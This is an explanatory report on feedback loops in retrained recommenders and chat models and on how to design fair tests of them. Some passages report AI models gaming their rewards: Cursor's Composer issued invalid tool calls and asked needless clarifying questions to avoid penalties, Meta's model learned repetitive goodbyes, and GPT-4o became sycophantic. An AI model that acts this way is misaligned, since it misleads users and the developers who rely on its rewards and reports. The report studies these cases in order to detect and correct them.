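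Some users lost more than others. When users got less value from the recommendations, their choices had generally also become more like their neighbours', so an average could hide a decline for people with unusual tastes. Because the simulation used invented users and tastes, it shows how retraining can reduce variety, but not how much it does so on a real service.

Chaney and colleagues also argue that data collected under one recommender favour similar recommenders in later tests. Suppose a provider with the two models from the traffic example tests new routers on requests whose answers got a positive rating, and scores each router by how often it picks the model that gave that answer. This test mostly measures agreement with the old router, so a router that always chooses A scores 89% and one that always chooses B scores 11%, although B is better.

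In a preliminary trial, weighting the data both increased users' benefit and reduced the excess overlap. The paper advises companies to at least log information about the deployed recommender alongside what users did.

### When users' tastes change as well

Chaney and colleagues kept each user's tastes fixed, but in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let interest in an item rise when the user clicks on it and fall when the user ignores it. They call interest *weakly degenerate* if it keeps drifting beyond any limit, even if it sometimes comes back, and *strongly degenerate* if it passes every limit and stays beyond it.

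Weak degeneracy requires only that showing an item always has some chance of raising interest further when interest is above a certain level, and some chance of lowering it further when interest is below that level. The degeneracy is strong if each showing can change interest by only a limited amount and, at extreme levels, pushes it further out by at least a fixed amount on average. Both results apply to an item that the system never stops showing.

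Under these conditions the recommender controls only how fast the user's interests drift. A perfectly accurate recommender that always shows the user's current favourites tends to cause rapid drift, because favourites get clicks and clicks strengthen interest. In simulations with 100 items, every system except the random one soon narrowed its recommendations to about five items.

Adding a little randomness to the accurate recommender sped up the drift, because it helped the system discover items whose appeal grew quickly, but adding more slowed the drift. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a pool of items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to appear endlessly. A film service can keep adding films, but a chatbot provider with four models can't add new ones at that pace, so exploration is the more practical remedy for the provider.

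Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes interest directly, so a real provider would need a good proxy for it to detect this kind of drift.

Beliefs might circulate in the same way. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model an assistant that learns its users' beliefs and repeats them back to users who treat it as an independent source, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. In their model, a trust of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. The group becomes certain of a false value when the number of users, multiplied by the assistant's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the assistant, exceeds 1. With 100 users, trust just over 0.1 in each direction is enough.

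An analysis of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models, found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of concepts in users' messages after new versions came out. In some cases variety increased over time. A new version can also change who uses a model and for what, so the drops are only weak evidence that models and users reinforce each other's beliefs.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

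Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company converts users' reactions to one version into rewards, then trains the next by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the version that Cursor is about to update, so the rewards reflect that version's behaviour. With older data, Cursor would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

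In a test on live users, this training made Composer 1.5's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and cut waiting time by 10.3%. But the training also taught Composer two tricks.

To read a file or run a command, Composer makes a *tool call*, an instruction in a format that the editor can carry out. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because doing so brought no negative reward. Suppose it succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and makes an invalid call on 20 of the other 40. The training data then contain 60 successes in 80 tasks, a success rate of 75% instead of 60%, but users get no more working code than before.

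Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. This has less effect in long sessions because, as Cursor notes in its account of the later Composer 2.5, one error among hundreds of tool calls hardly changes the final reward. For that model, Cursor inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the turn of the mistake and trained the model on the corrected probabilities for that turn.

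Composer's other trick was to ask the user to clarify the request instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so asking let it avoid a penalty. Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept then averages −0.2, so asking scores better however clear the request was. Composer's rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

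Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so if the reward captures what they want, a model can raise it only by getting better. Any trick that raises the reward without helping users is then a "bug report" that reveals a flaw in the reward.

The argument is partly right, since people waiting for code do notice when none arrives. But it depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both cases the reward did not. A user's annoyance at a broken tool call did not help while Cursor was discarding the example. Cursor discovered the unnecessary questions by monitoring the editing rate. It also runs each new version on its test suites before release, including CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a benchmark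 of real-world software engineering. Real users are most useful for exposing tricks when the company also records something that the reward leaves out.

### Meta's training on hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, called a Love reaction, and they do this for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week.

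They then trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No weight on Love | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
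| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in Love reactions is statistically solid, but it is only 280 more reactions per million prompts. It came with about 21,000 more answers per million that contained "bye". Answers from both versions trained on Love reactions also contained about half as many follow-up questions.

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and Nie and colleagues found the same habit with thumbs on Meta's AI characters. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. As a result, the most heavily trained version of the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user's message was unclear.

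The reward model also penalised some justified refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. Han and colleagues say that Love reactions rose by up to 28% while the models maintained helpfulness and safety, but that claim is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. The version with the smaller weight looks like the better compromise.

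The experiment covers only one round of the feedback loop. If Meta trained the next reward model on conversations with the most heavily trained version, almost four times as many answers in the data would contain "bye". The use of "bye" would then grow or fade depending on whether users kept rewarding it once it became tiresome, which the experiment didn't test.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

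The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

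Adding a reward for predicted thumbs-up ratings can lead a model to favor flattery even if the primary reward is unchanged. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the primary reward but 3 points higher on predicted thumbs-up ratings. If the primary reward gets 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores 1 point higher overall, but with equal weights the flattering answer scores half a point higher. A company therefore has to test combinations of rewards as well as each one separately.

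OpenAI's results on its standard test sets were generally good, but none of its checks before release specifically measured flattery. Some of its expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone than about flattery. Its small user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should get more of them, whether or not its advice is good.

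The timing of feedback also mattered, because an immediate thumbs-up can't reflect later regret. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Users helped expose the problem, as Cursor's argument predicts, but only after users in the trial had helped the update pass.

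OpenAI then said it would add tests for flattery and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when user trials look good. The episode is strong evidence that user ratings can reward the wrong behaviour in training and then help get it approved for launch. It is weaker evidence that the problem compounds from one model to the next, because OpenAI withdrew the update before it could train another model on the results.

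### Political sorting between assistants

The loops so far involve one company's products. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, ask what happens if people choose between companies' assistants partly on political grounds, and each assistant then learns from its own users. Their evidence for the steps of this process varies in kind:

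| Step | Evidence | What is real |
|---|---|---|
| Politics influences which assistant people choose | An experiment with 1,884 Americans and four AI systems, first reported elsewhere | The people and their choices |
| Feedback from different audiences makes models differ | Training of three open models on feedback constructed from opinion surveys | The models and the survey answers, but not the feedback |
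| Choices and training reinforce each other | 5,000 simulated users and four models represented as points on a political scale | Nothing, though the experiments guided the settings |

In the experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap was about 20 percentage points in a task that paid people for accurate answers.

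To test the effect of feedback, the researchers trained two copies of the same model. One learned from an invented audience that was 90% Democratic, and the other from one that was 90% Republican. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose different answers on 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the copies differed on average in the direction of their audiences' politics.

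These conditions are deliberately extreme. With gentler training, the differences fell to 3% for Qwen and 4% for Mistral. In the main test, pairs were not trained on identical audiences, so chance may explain some of the disagreement, though not its consistent political direction.

In the simulation, users favour the model closest to their own position, between −1 on the left and 1 on the right. After each round, every model moves according to this rule:

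**new position = old position + *η* × (audience's average − old position) − *λ* × old position**

Here *η* is how strongly the model responds to its audience, and *λ* is how strongly the provider pulls it back to the centre. With *η* at 0.05 and *λ* at 0.01, a model whose audience stays at an average of 0.32 (a 90–10 split) settles at about 0.27. Raising *λ* to 0.05 lowers that to 0.16. But audiences don't stay fixed, because a model that moves right attracts more users from the right, whose feedback moves it further.

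Small initial differences largely determined which side each model ended up on. When the researchers shuffled feedback between models but left users' choices alone, the separation almost disappeared, so in the simulation the separation came from each model learning from its own audience. Pooling everyone's feedback also suppressed it. In a separate training experiment with a smaller Qwen model, full pooling reduced disagreement between the copies from 32% to 4%, although the team ran each condition only once.

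The simulation doesn't show that real assistants are diverging. Its main setting assumes that users are highly sensitive to political fit, and with other plausible settings the initial differences shrink. Törnberg and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested whether users would notice the differences created by such training and switch assistants because of them. The loop can't occur unless users do both. The training results still give a provider good reason to check whose feedback it learns from.

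### Telling a loop from an improvement

Rising ratings after retraining may mean that the model has improved, that it now gets easier requests, or that it has learned to collect ratings. To separate these, a provider can keep a fixed set of test requests and a frozen copy of an older model. Suppose users' approval rises from 70% in January to 80% in June, and independent reviewers grade a sample of answers from both months without knowing which model wrote them:

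| What is measured | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Users' approval of the current model | 70% | 80% |
| Reviewers' approval of the current model on that month's requests | 70% | 77% |
| Reviewers' approval of January's model on that month's requests | 70% | 75% |
| Reviewers' approval of the current model on January's requests | 70% | 72% |

January's model hasn't changed, so its 5-point rise must come from easier requests. The current model beats it by 2 points on June's requests and has also gained 2 points on January's requests, so the real improvement is 2 points. The other 3 points appear only in users' ratings and could come from a new rating button or from the model having learned to please users.

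The fixed requests have to stay out of the training data, and the grades have to come from a source that plays no part in training. On a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, Meta's Love reward model predicted changes in live reactions with a correlation of 0.95 across ten model versions. But the team hadn't trained those versions to earn Love reactions. Once the team trained for them, the same reward model could give high scores to needless goodbyes, even on fixed prompts.

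Researchers detected the goodbyes by counting them and by tracking follow-up questions and scores from a separate helpfulness model. Cursor similarly tracked how often Composer edited code. Such checks work best if the provider chooses them before training and keeps them out of the reward, because a measure used in the reward is no longer independent evidence. To check for political drift, Törnberg and colleagues suggest testing each update against audiences of different compositions.

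A provider can also test for a feedback loop it doesn't know about. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes adding a little random noise to a system's predictions and checking whether the noise affects later predictions. Suppose a provider raises a router's quality scores by 2 points for a random half of request types. If next month's scores for those types are on average 1 point higher than for the others, half of the change has fed back into the scores. Choosing the types at random rules out the possibility that they were improving anyway. As *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) explains, more noise makes feedback easier to measure but worsens the predictions people are using. Finding feedback can also alert a company that another team is using the scores in an unplanned way.

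Even a randomised trial can mislead if both groups' data train the same model. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) shows that the shared model then differs from one trained on either group's data alone. Suppose a new interface prompts users to write clearer corrections, and the provider trains one model on everyone's conversations. Users with the old interface also benefit from the better model, so the trial underestimates what the new interface would achieve if everyone had it. Training a separate copy on each group's data would avoid the mixing, but each copy would learn from less data.

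## Collecting data that need less correction

Every correction described so far depends on assumptions that can't be checked from the log, such as why the router chose a model or which users leave ratings. A provider can avoid some of these assumptions by assigning models at random to a small share of its requests. In this *randomised slice*, every model gets the same mix of requests, apart from chance differences.

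### Designing the slice

The provider first has to decide what it wants to measure, because that determines which requests the slice must include. To compare two models on all requests, it has to assign the requests in the slice to the models before the router acts. If it drew the slice from requests the router had already sent to the main model, it would learn only which model is better on those requests, which are mostly easy.

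A chatbot provider that assigns models at random should usually do so by conversation or by user, because switching between messages would make one model continue a conversation that another had begun. The provider can also limit random assignment to people who let the product choose the model, so that anyone who picks a model by name still gets it.

The log has to record the probability that each request would go to the model that received it, because providers often change this probability during a test. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, satisfy 60% of requests on weekdays and 80% at the weekend, when people ask easier things. B gets 10% of 1,000 weekday requests and then 50% of 1,000 weekend requests, and A gets the rest. In the combined log, B satisfies 77% of its requests and A satisfies 67%. An analyst who has the probabilities can weight each answer by the inverse of its assignment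 probability, which gives both models the same score.

Each result should count towards the model randomly assigned to the request, even if a fallback produced the answer. If a safety filter diverted A's hardest requests and the analyst dropped them, A's remaining requests would be easier than B's. Keeping them lets the analyst measure what users get when the provider offers A or B, and the log of which model served each request shows how often a fallback answered.

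The provider should also set aside a group of users whose conversations are never used to train any model, router or reward model, so that their requests can be used for testing. All of a user's conversations have to be excluded from training, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. These users still get models trained on everyone else's data, so the provider can't use this group to learn what the product would be like without the feedback loop. For that, some users would have to stay on an older version.

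Finally, the provider writes down its decision rule before any results arrive, including the sample size, the smallest difference that matters and the results that would block a launch despite good ratings. Otherwise it may stop the test whenever the model it favours is ahead. Checking for a significant difference ten times during a test, instead of once at the end, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%.

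*Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) describes a routing experiment with a plan of this kind. Because the plan listed five outcomes, readers can see that the paper reports two in full and one in part, and leaves two for a later test on real traffic. The experiment also shows why repeating test cases adds little information. Each group had 400 requests but only 60 different test cases, and a repeated case always got the same classification. For an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 13 points with 60 independent cases, compared with 5 points with 400.

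### How many ratings a comparison takes

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' satisfaction rates, then:

**ratings per model = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

The 7.85 comes from two conventional standards, a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equally good models and an 80% chance (called *power*) of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

| True satisfaction rates | Ratings per model | Requests per model if 2% get a rating |
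|---|---|---|
| 60% and 61% | 37,500 | 1,880,000 |
| 60% and 62% | 9,300 | 466,000 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 73,000 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 18,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many requests. A product with 10 million requests a day that puts 1% of them into a test gives each of two models 50,000 requests a day, enough to detect the two-point difference in nine or ten days. A company with 100,000 requests a day would need two and a half years, unless it tested on far more than 1% of its traffic.

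The test usually needs more ratings than the formula gives, because the formula holds only if ratings are independent. If each rater leaves three ratings and the same rater's ratings have a correlation of 0.3, the test needs 60% more ratings.

Random assignment also doesn't change who leaves a rating. If dissatisfied users are four times as likely to rate, as in the thousand-request example, true satisfaction rates of 60% and 62% appear as about 27% and 29%. The better model still ranks first only if both models' users have the same rating habits. For example, a model that said goodbye more often could get extra positive ratings from users who rate at the end of a chat.

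The alternative is to pay people to judge a random sample of requests. The two-point comparison then takes about 18,700 judgements in total, however rarely users leave ratings. At a hypothetical price of $2 each, they would cost about $37,000.

Paid judging costs less if the judges grade both models' answers to the same requests, because only requests on which one model succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If those make up 20% of requests, a sample of about 3,900 is enough, which takes 7,800 judgements and costs about $16,000. However, the judges don't know what each user wanted, and they have to read people's conversations. Paying is probably the better choice for a small company. A large one can use a paid sample to check whether its free ratings favour the same model.

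### When each model learns from the other's traffic

An *A/B test* assigns users at random to one of two versions. Its results can still be misleading when both versions train on a shared pool of data, as is standard practice for recommender systems. Chat models that stay fixed throughout the test avoid this problem. It does affect routers that retrain on new traffic, and it would also affect a frequently retrained coding model like Cursor's Composer.

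*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. A simplified version of the paper's equations shows how this bias can reverse a result. Suppose model A satisfies 60% of users before learning from feedback and model B satisfies 58%. Both models learn equally well from any given conversation, but B asks more clarifying questions, so its conversations are more useful for training. A would gain 2 percentage points if everyone used A, and B would gain 8 if everyone used B.

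| Design | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same model | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| Even split, pooled training data | 65% | 63% | −2 points |
| Even split, separate training data | 61% | 62% | 1 point |
| Whole groups of similar users assigned together | 62.6% | 65.4% | 2.8 points |

With pooled data, both models gain 5 points, and A wins because it also learns from B's conversations. Separating the data correctly puts B ahead but understates its lead, because each model learns from half as many conversations. The last row assumes that 80% of what a model learns about a user comes from that user's own group, such as a country.

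Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items. In the worst cases, an ordinary A/B test overstated nearly tenfold how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations. Separating the two algorithms' training data reduced the error, and so did dividing the items as well as the users between the algorithms. Assigning whole groups helped least in their main setting and gave less precise results, but it avoided the added error that comes from training on less data.

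They also looked for the bias in a live test that assigned whole countries to either the new algorithm or the old one. The new algorithm recommended more recently published content. People in countries that kept the old algorithm also consumed more of this content if their tastes overlapped with those of people in the treated countries. This is consistent with the effect spreading through the training data, although the researchers acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison of countries can't prove it.

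New versions may also look worse than they are because they get so little traffic. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a new format for preview images at the games company Roblox. Two tests before launch found no significant effect, but analyses after each launch found an improvement, perhaps because creators redesigned their images once the format was widespread. The paper gives no effect sizes, and other things may have changed after launch. With chatbots, users rather than creators may adapt, by learning how to write requests for a new model.

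### When the order reverses

For a company choosing between two versions, misjudging the size of the difference is less serious than misjudging which version is better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when sharing data reverses the comparison between programs that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. A *greedy* program always picks the option with the best record so far. Alone, it can get stuck on a poor option permanently, so its expected total loss grows in proportion to time. If it shares data with a program that keeps trying alternatives, its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit. The other program takes the losses from trying bad options and so looks worse, although it would do far better than the greedy program if each ran alone.

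In the cases studied, sharing data doesn't reverse the order of two programs when the worse one is worse because it experiments too much. A company can therefore worry less about a reversal when the version that appears worse is the one that tries more options than it should.

Li and colleagues also propose giving more traffic to the apparent winner and checking whether overall results get worse, which requires no separate data. In the example with pooled data, A leads by 2 points at every split, but raising its share from 50% to 80% lowers overall satisfaction from 64% to 62.8% because fewer of B's useful conversations enter the pool. The provider has to rule out other causes of a decline during those weeks, such as harder requests.

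Alternating versions A and B weekly for all users would also ensure that only one is in use at a time. But demand changes from week to week, and users' experience with one version affects their use of the other. For example, a user may come back in B's week because of a good answer from A.

### Separate, weighted and filtered training data

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* proposes a compromise between pooling the two groups' training data and keeping it separate. A small program estimates how likely each record is to have come from each group, and these estimates determine how much the record counts in training. In an evenly split test, a record with a 30% chance of coming from the new version's group gets a weight of 0.6 in training the new version and 1.4 in training the old one.

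The paper simulated a video service that compared two ranking formulas, with 1.28 million users per test. The table shows the error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points:

| Training during the test | Average error, even split | Spread between tests | Average error, 20% on the new version | False alarms when both versions were identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
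| Pooled | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 4% |
| Separate | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 94% |
| None | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 6% |
| Weighted | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 45% |

Separate training was nearly right on average in an even split, but any single test could be well off, and 94 of 100 tests found a significant difference between identical versions. The usual margin of error covers differences between users, but not the way two models drift apart when they train on different data. Training several copies of each version would reveal that drift, though it requires more training. Weighting had the smallest average error, but its 45% false-alarm rate means it needs a wider margin too. Its false-alarm rates were lower for the other two measures, at 9% for watching time and 11% for finishing rate.

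In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on a live advertising system. Their filters let a new model train on the old model's records only where the two models would have chosen similar adverts or made similar bids. To see which method distorted the new model least, they first gave it all the traffic for two days, which produced a reference version free of interference. They then split traffic between the old and new models for two days, trained four more versions on different selections of the data, and compared all five for three days.

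A click cost 19.58 in local currency under the reference version, 9.73 with pooled data and 10.74 with separate data. Two filtered versions came closer to the reference, at 20.02 and 24.94. The lower costs show that the test had produced a different model from the one the company would get after a full launch, although cheaper clicks would normally look like a success. The evidence is thin because the test covered one advertiser and the margins of error overlapped. The procedure is more useful than the result because it lets a company measure interference instead of assuming that a correction has removed it.

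### Confounding from ordinary engineering

A shared log can also be misleading when two versions use different information. Suppose a provider tests two routers on coding requests, half of them hard. As in the earlier routing example, model S satisfies 60% of hard requests and 90% of easy ones, while model W satisfies 50% and 85%. Router A has no information about difficulty and tries both models equally often. Router B has this information and sends hard requests to S and easy ones to W.

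| Log | S's success | W's success |
|---|---|---|
| Router A's own | 75% | 67.5% |
| Router B's own | 60% | 85% |
| Both pooled | 67.5% | 76% |

If A trains on the pooled log, it learns to send coding requests to W, the worse model. A then does badly in the test partly because it learned from B's data.

*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) simulated this problem at the advertising company Criteo. The version with less information got fewer clicks for as long as the test ran. Training each version on its own log fixed the problem but left less data for each. Another remedy is to estimate success separately for hard and easy requests and then average the estimates, which brings S back to 75% even though router A has no information about difficulty when it routes a request.

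The same mistake can happen without an A/B test. In another simulation, a team stopped using one piece of information about users and trained the simpler system on the previous day's log, which the original system had shaped. Clicks fell for a day, then recovered once the training log came from the simpler system. Companies also create the problem when one team predicts clicks, another predicts sales, and each uses different information. The paper argues convincingly that these practices can cause confounding, but it doesn't measure how many real systems have this problem. Its description of confounding as "pervasive" is therefore a judgement based on how common the practices are.

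### Which remedies researchers have tested on live users

Stoecker and colleagues searched for methods against bias in feedback loops that researchers had tested over repeated retraining or on live users. Of 347 papers, 24 qualified. Counting the entries in their classification gives:

| Where the method acts | Studies | Tested on live users |
|---|---|---|
| On the data before training, for example by resampling | 2 | 1 |
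| During training, for example by reweighting records or changing the reward | 17 | 7 |
| On the finished recommendations, for example by reordering them | 3 | 1 |
| Through an added component | 2 | 1 |

Only ten of the 24 studies used live tests, three of them alongside simulations. Seven of those ten measured performance, such as click rates, but not fairness. A rise in clicks is weak evidence that a method has reduced bias, because clicks are also the data that drive the feedback loop. The review can't rank the methods by effect, since the studies used different measures and had no common simulator. It therefore doesn't show that the most popular approach, changing the training, works best.

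### Refusals, paid plans and attachment to a model

A provider can't responsibly switch off its safety filter for a random half of requests about weapons. Instead, as with other blocked requests, experts can grade answers that no user sees. This measures the quality of the answers, but not whether users would have understood them, acted on them or asked for something worse next. Stored answers to dangerous questions are also a security risk. The provider can still assign requests at random to two filters, as in the earlier biology example, if it considers both equally safe.

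Paid access is easier to randomise but can provoke people outside the test. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its pricing page so that Claude Code was no longer listed on the $20 plan, only on plans costing $100 or more. Willison (2026) recounts in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* that the company's head of growth then explained that this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups, and that changing the public pages had been a mistake. Willison spent an hour trying to find out what had happened and wrote that the episode had shaken his trust in Anthropic's openness about prices. A manager at OpenAI responded by promising that its rival product would stay on the free and $20 plans.

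The publicity also made the test less reliable. People in the other 98% saw the change too, and some may have put off subscribing, so the comparison group no longer showed normal behaviour. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that customers were already angry about Claude Code's declining quality. That anger could have affected sign-ups in both groups. Offering a random group extra access for a month would cause less resentment than taking access away. It would show how people use the extra access when it is free, but not what they would pay for it.

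Users attached to one model, as some were to GPT-4o, are unlikely to accept a random replacement. A provider can instead ask for volunteers and randomly assign each one a model. This makes the comparison fair for the volunteers, but the people who depend most on the old model are probably the least likely to sign up.

Public voting sites rely on volunteers too. On *RouteJudge* (2026), users enter a request and a budget, several routers recommend models, and users vote between two anonymous answers. The site stores the routers' recommendations, the cost, and the waiting time with each vote, so it can score the routers as well as the models. Its visitors may still make different requests than a company's customers do, and they compare answers side by side instead of relying on one.

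### Introducing a change in stages

A provider that plans to release a change to everyone can release it to different groups on different dates, in random order. The groups still waiting show what would have happened without the change. The comparison ends once the last group gets the change, so it can miss slow effects, and other changes in the same weeks can obscure the result.

Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 show how hard unplanned staggering is to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

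| Change | In effect |
|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April |

The changes affected different parts of the traffic, and the first two overlapped for 12 days. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with the third change, and Anthropic discovered its effect only by removing lines from the instructions and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

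User ratings might not have revealed that drop quickly. If it had lowered satisfaction from 60% to 57%, detecting it would have taken about 4,200 ratings per version, or 210,000 requests per version if users rated 2% of them. Anthropic has since promised broader tests, waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. A gradual rollout gives a fair comparison only if the users who get the change first are chosen at random. If keen users can opt in early, their results will reflect their habits as well as the change.

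### What a test costs the people in it

Any comparison gives some people the weaker model. In the two-point example, 466,000 requests go to the model with 60% satisfaction instead of the one with 62%, so about 9,300 more answers disappoint users. On a product with 10 million requests a day, choosing the weaker model for everyone would produce 200,000 more disappointing answers every day. If the test prevents that mistake, it makes up for the extra 9,300 in little more than an hour.

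A larger gap leads to fewer disappointing answers in total, provided that the test stops as soon as it has enough data. Detecting a drop from 60% to 40% takes only about 4,700 requests per model and produces about 940 more disappointing answers. But these totals give a dull poem the same weight as bad advice about medication, so the provider should exclude from the slice any requests where a poor answer could do serious harm.

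The argument for testing models without asking each user is that providers change models anyway, and an untested change exposes every user to any problems it has. When nobody knows which model is better, random assignment doesn't knowingly give anyone a worse one. But the provider should ask first if it already expects one model to be worse, for instance because it is cheaper to run, or if the user has paid for a particular model.

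For ordinary tests, a clear notice and a way to opt out seem enough. The provider can tell users that the model answering them may be chosen at random, without revealing which model it was, so that the name doesn't influence their ratings. If people opt out before being assigned a model, the comparison among those who remain is still fair, though its result may not apply to those who left. The provider can also let anyone in the test rerun a request on their usual model, as long as the original result stays in the analysis.
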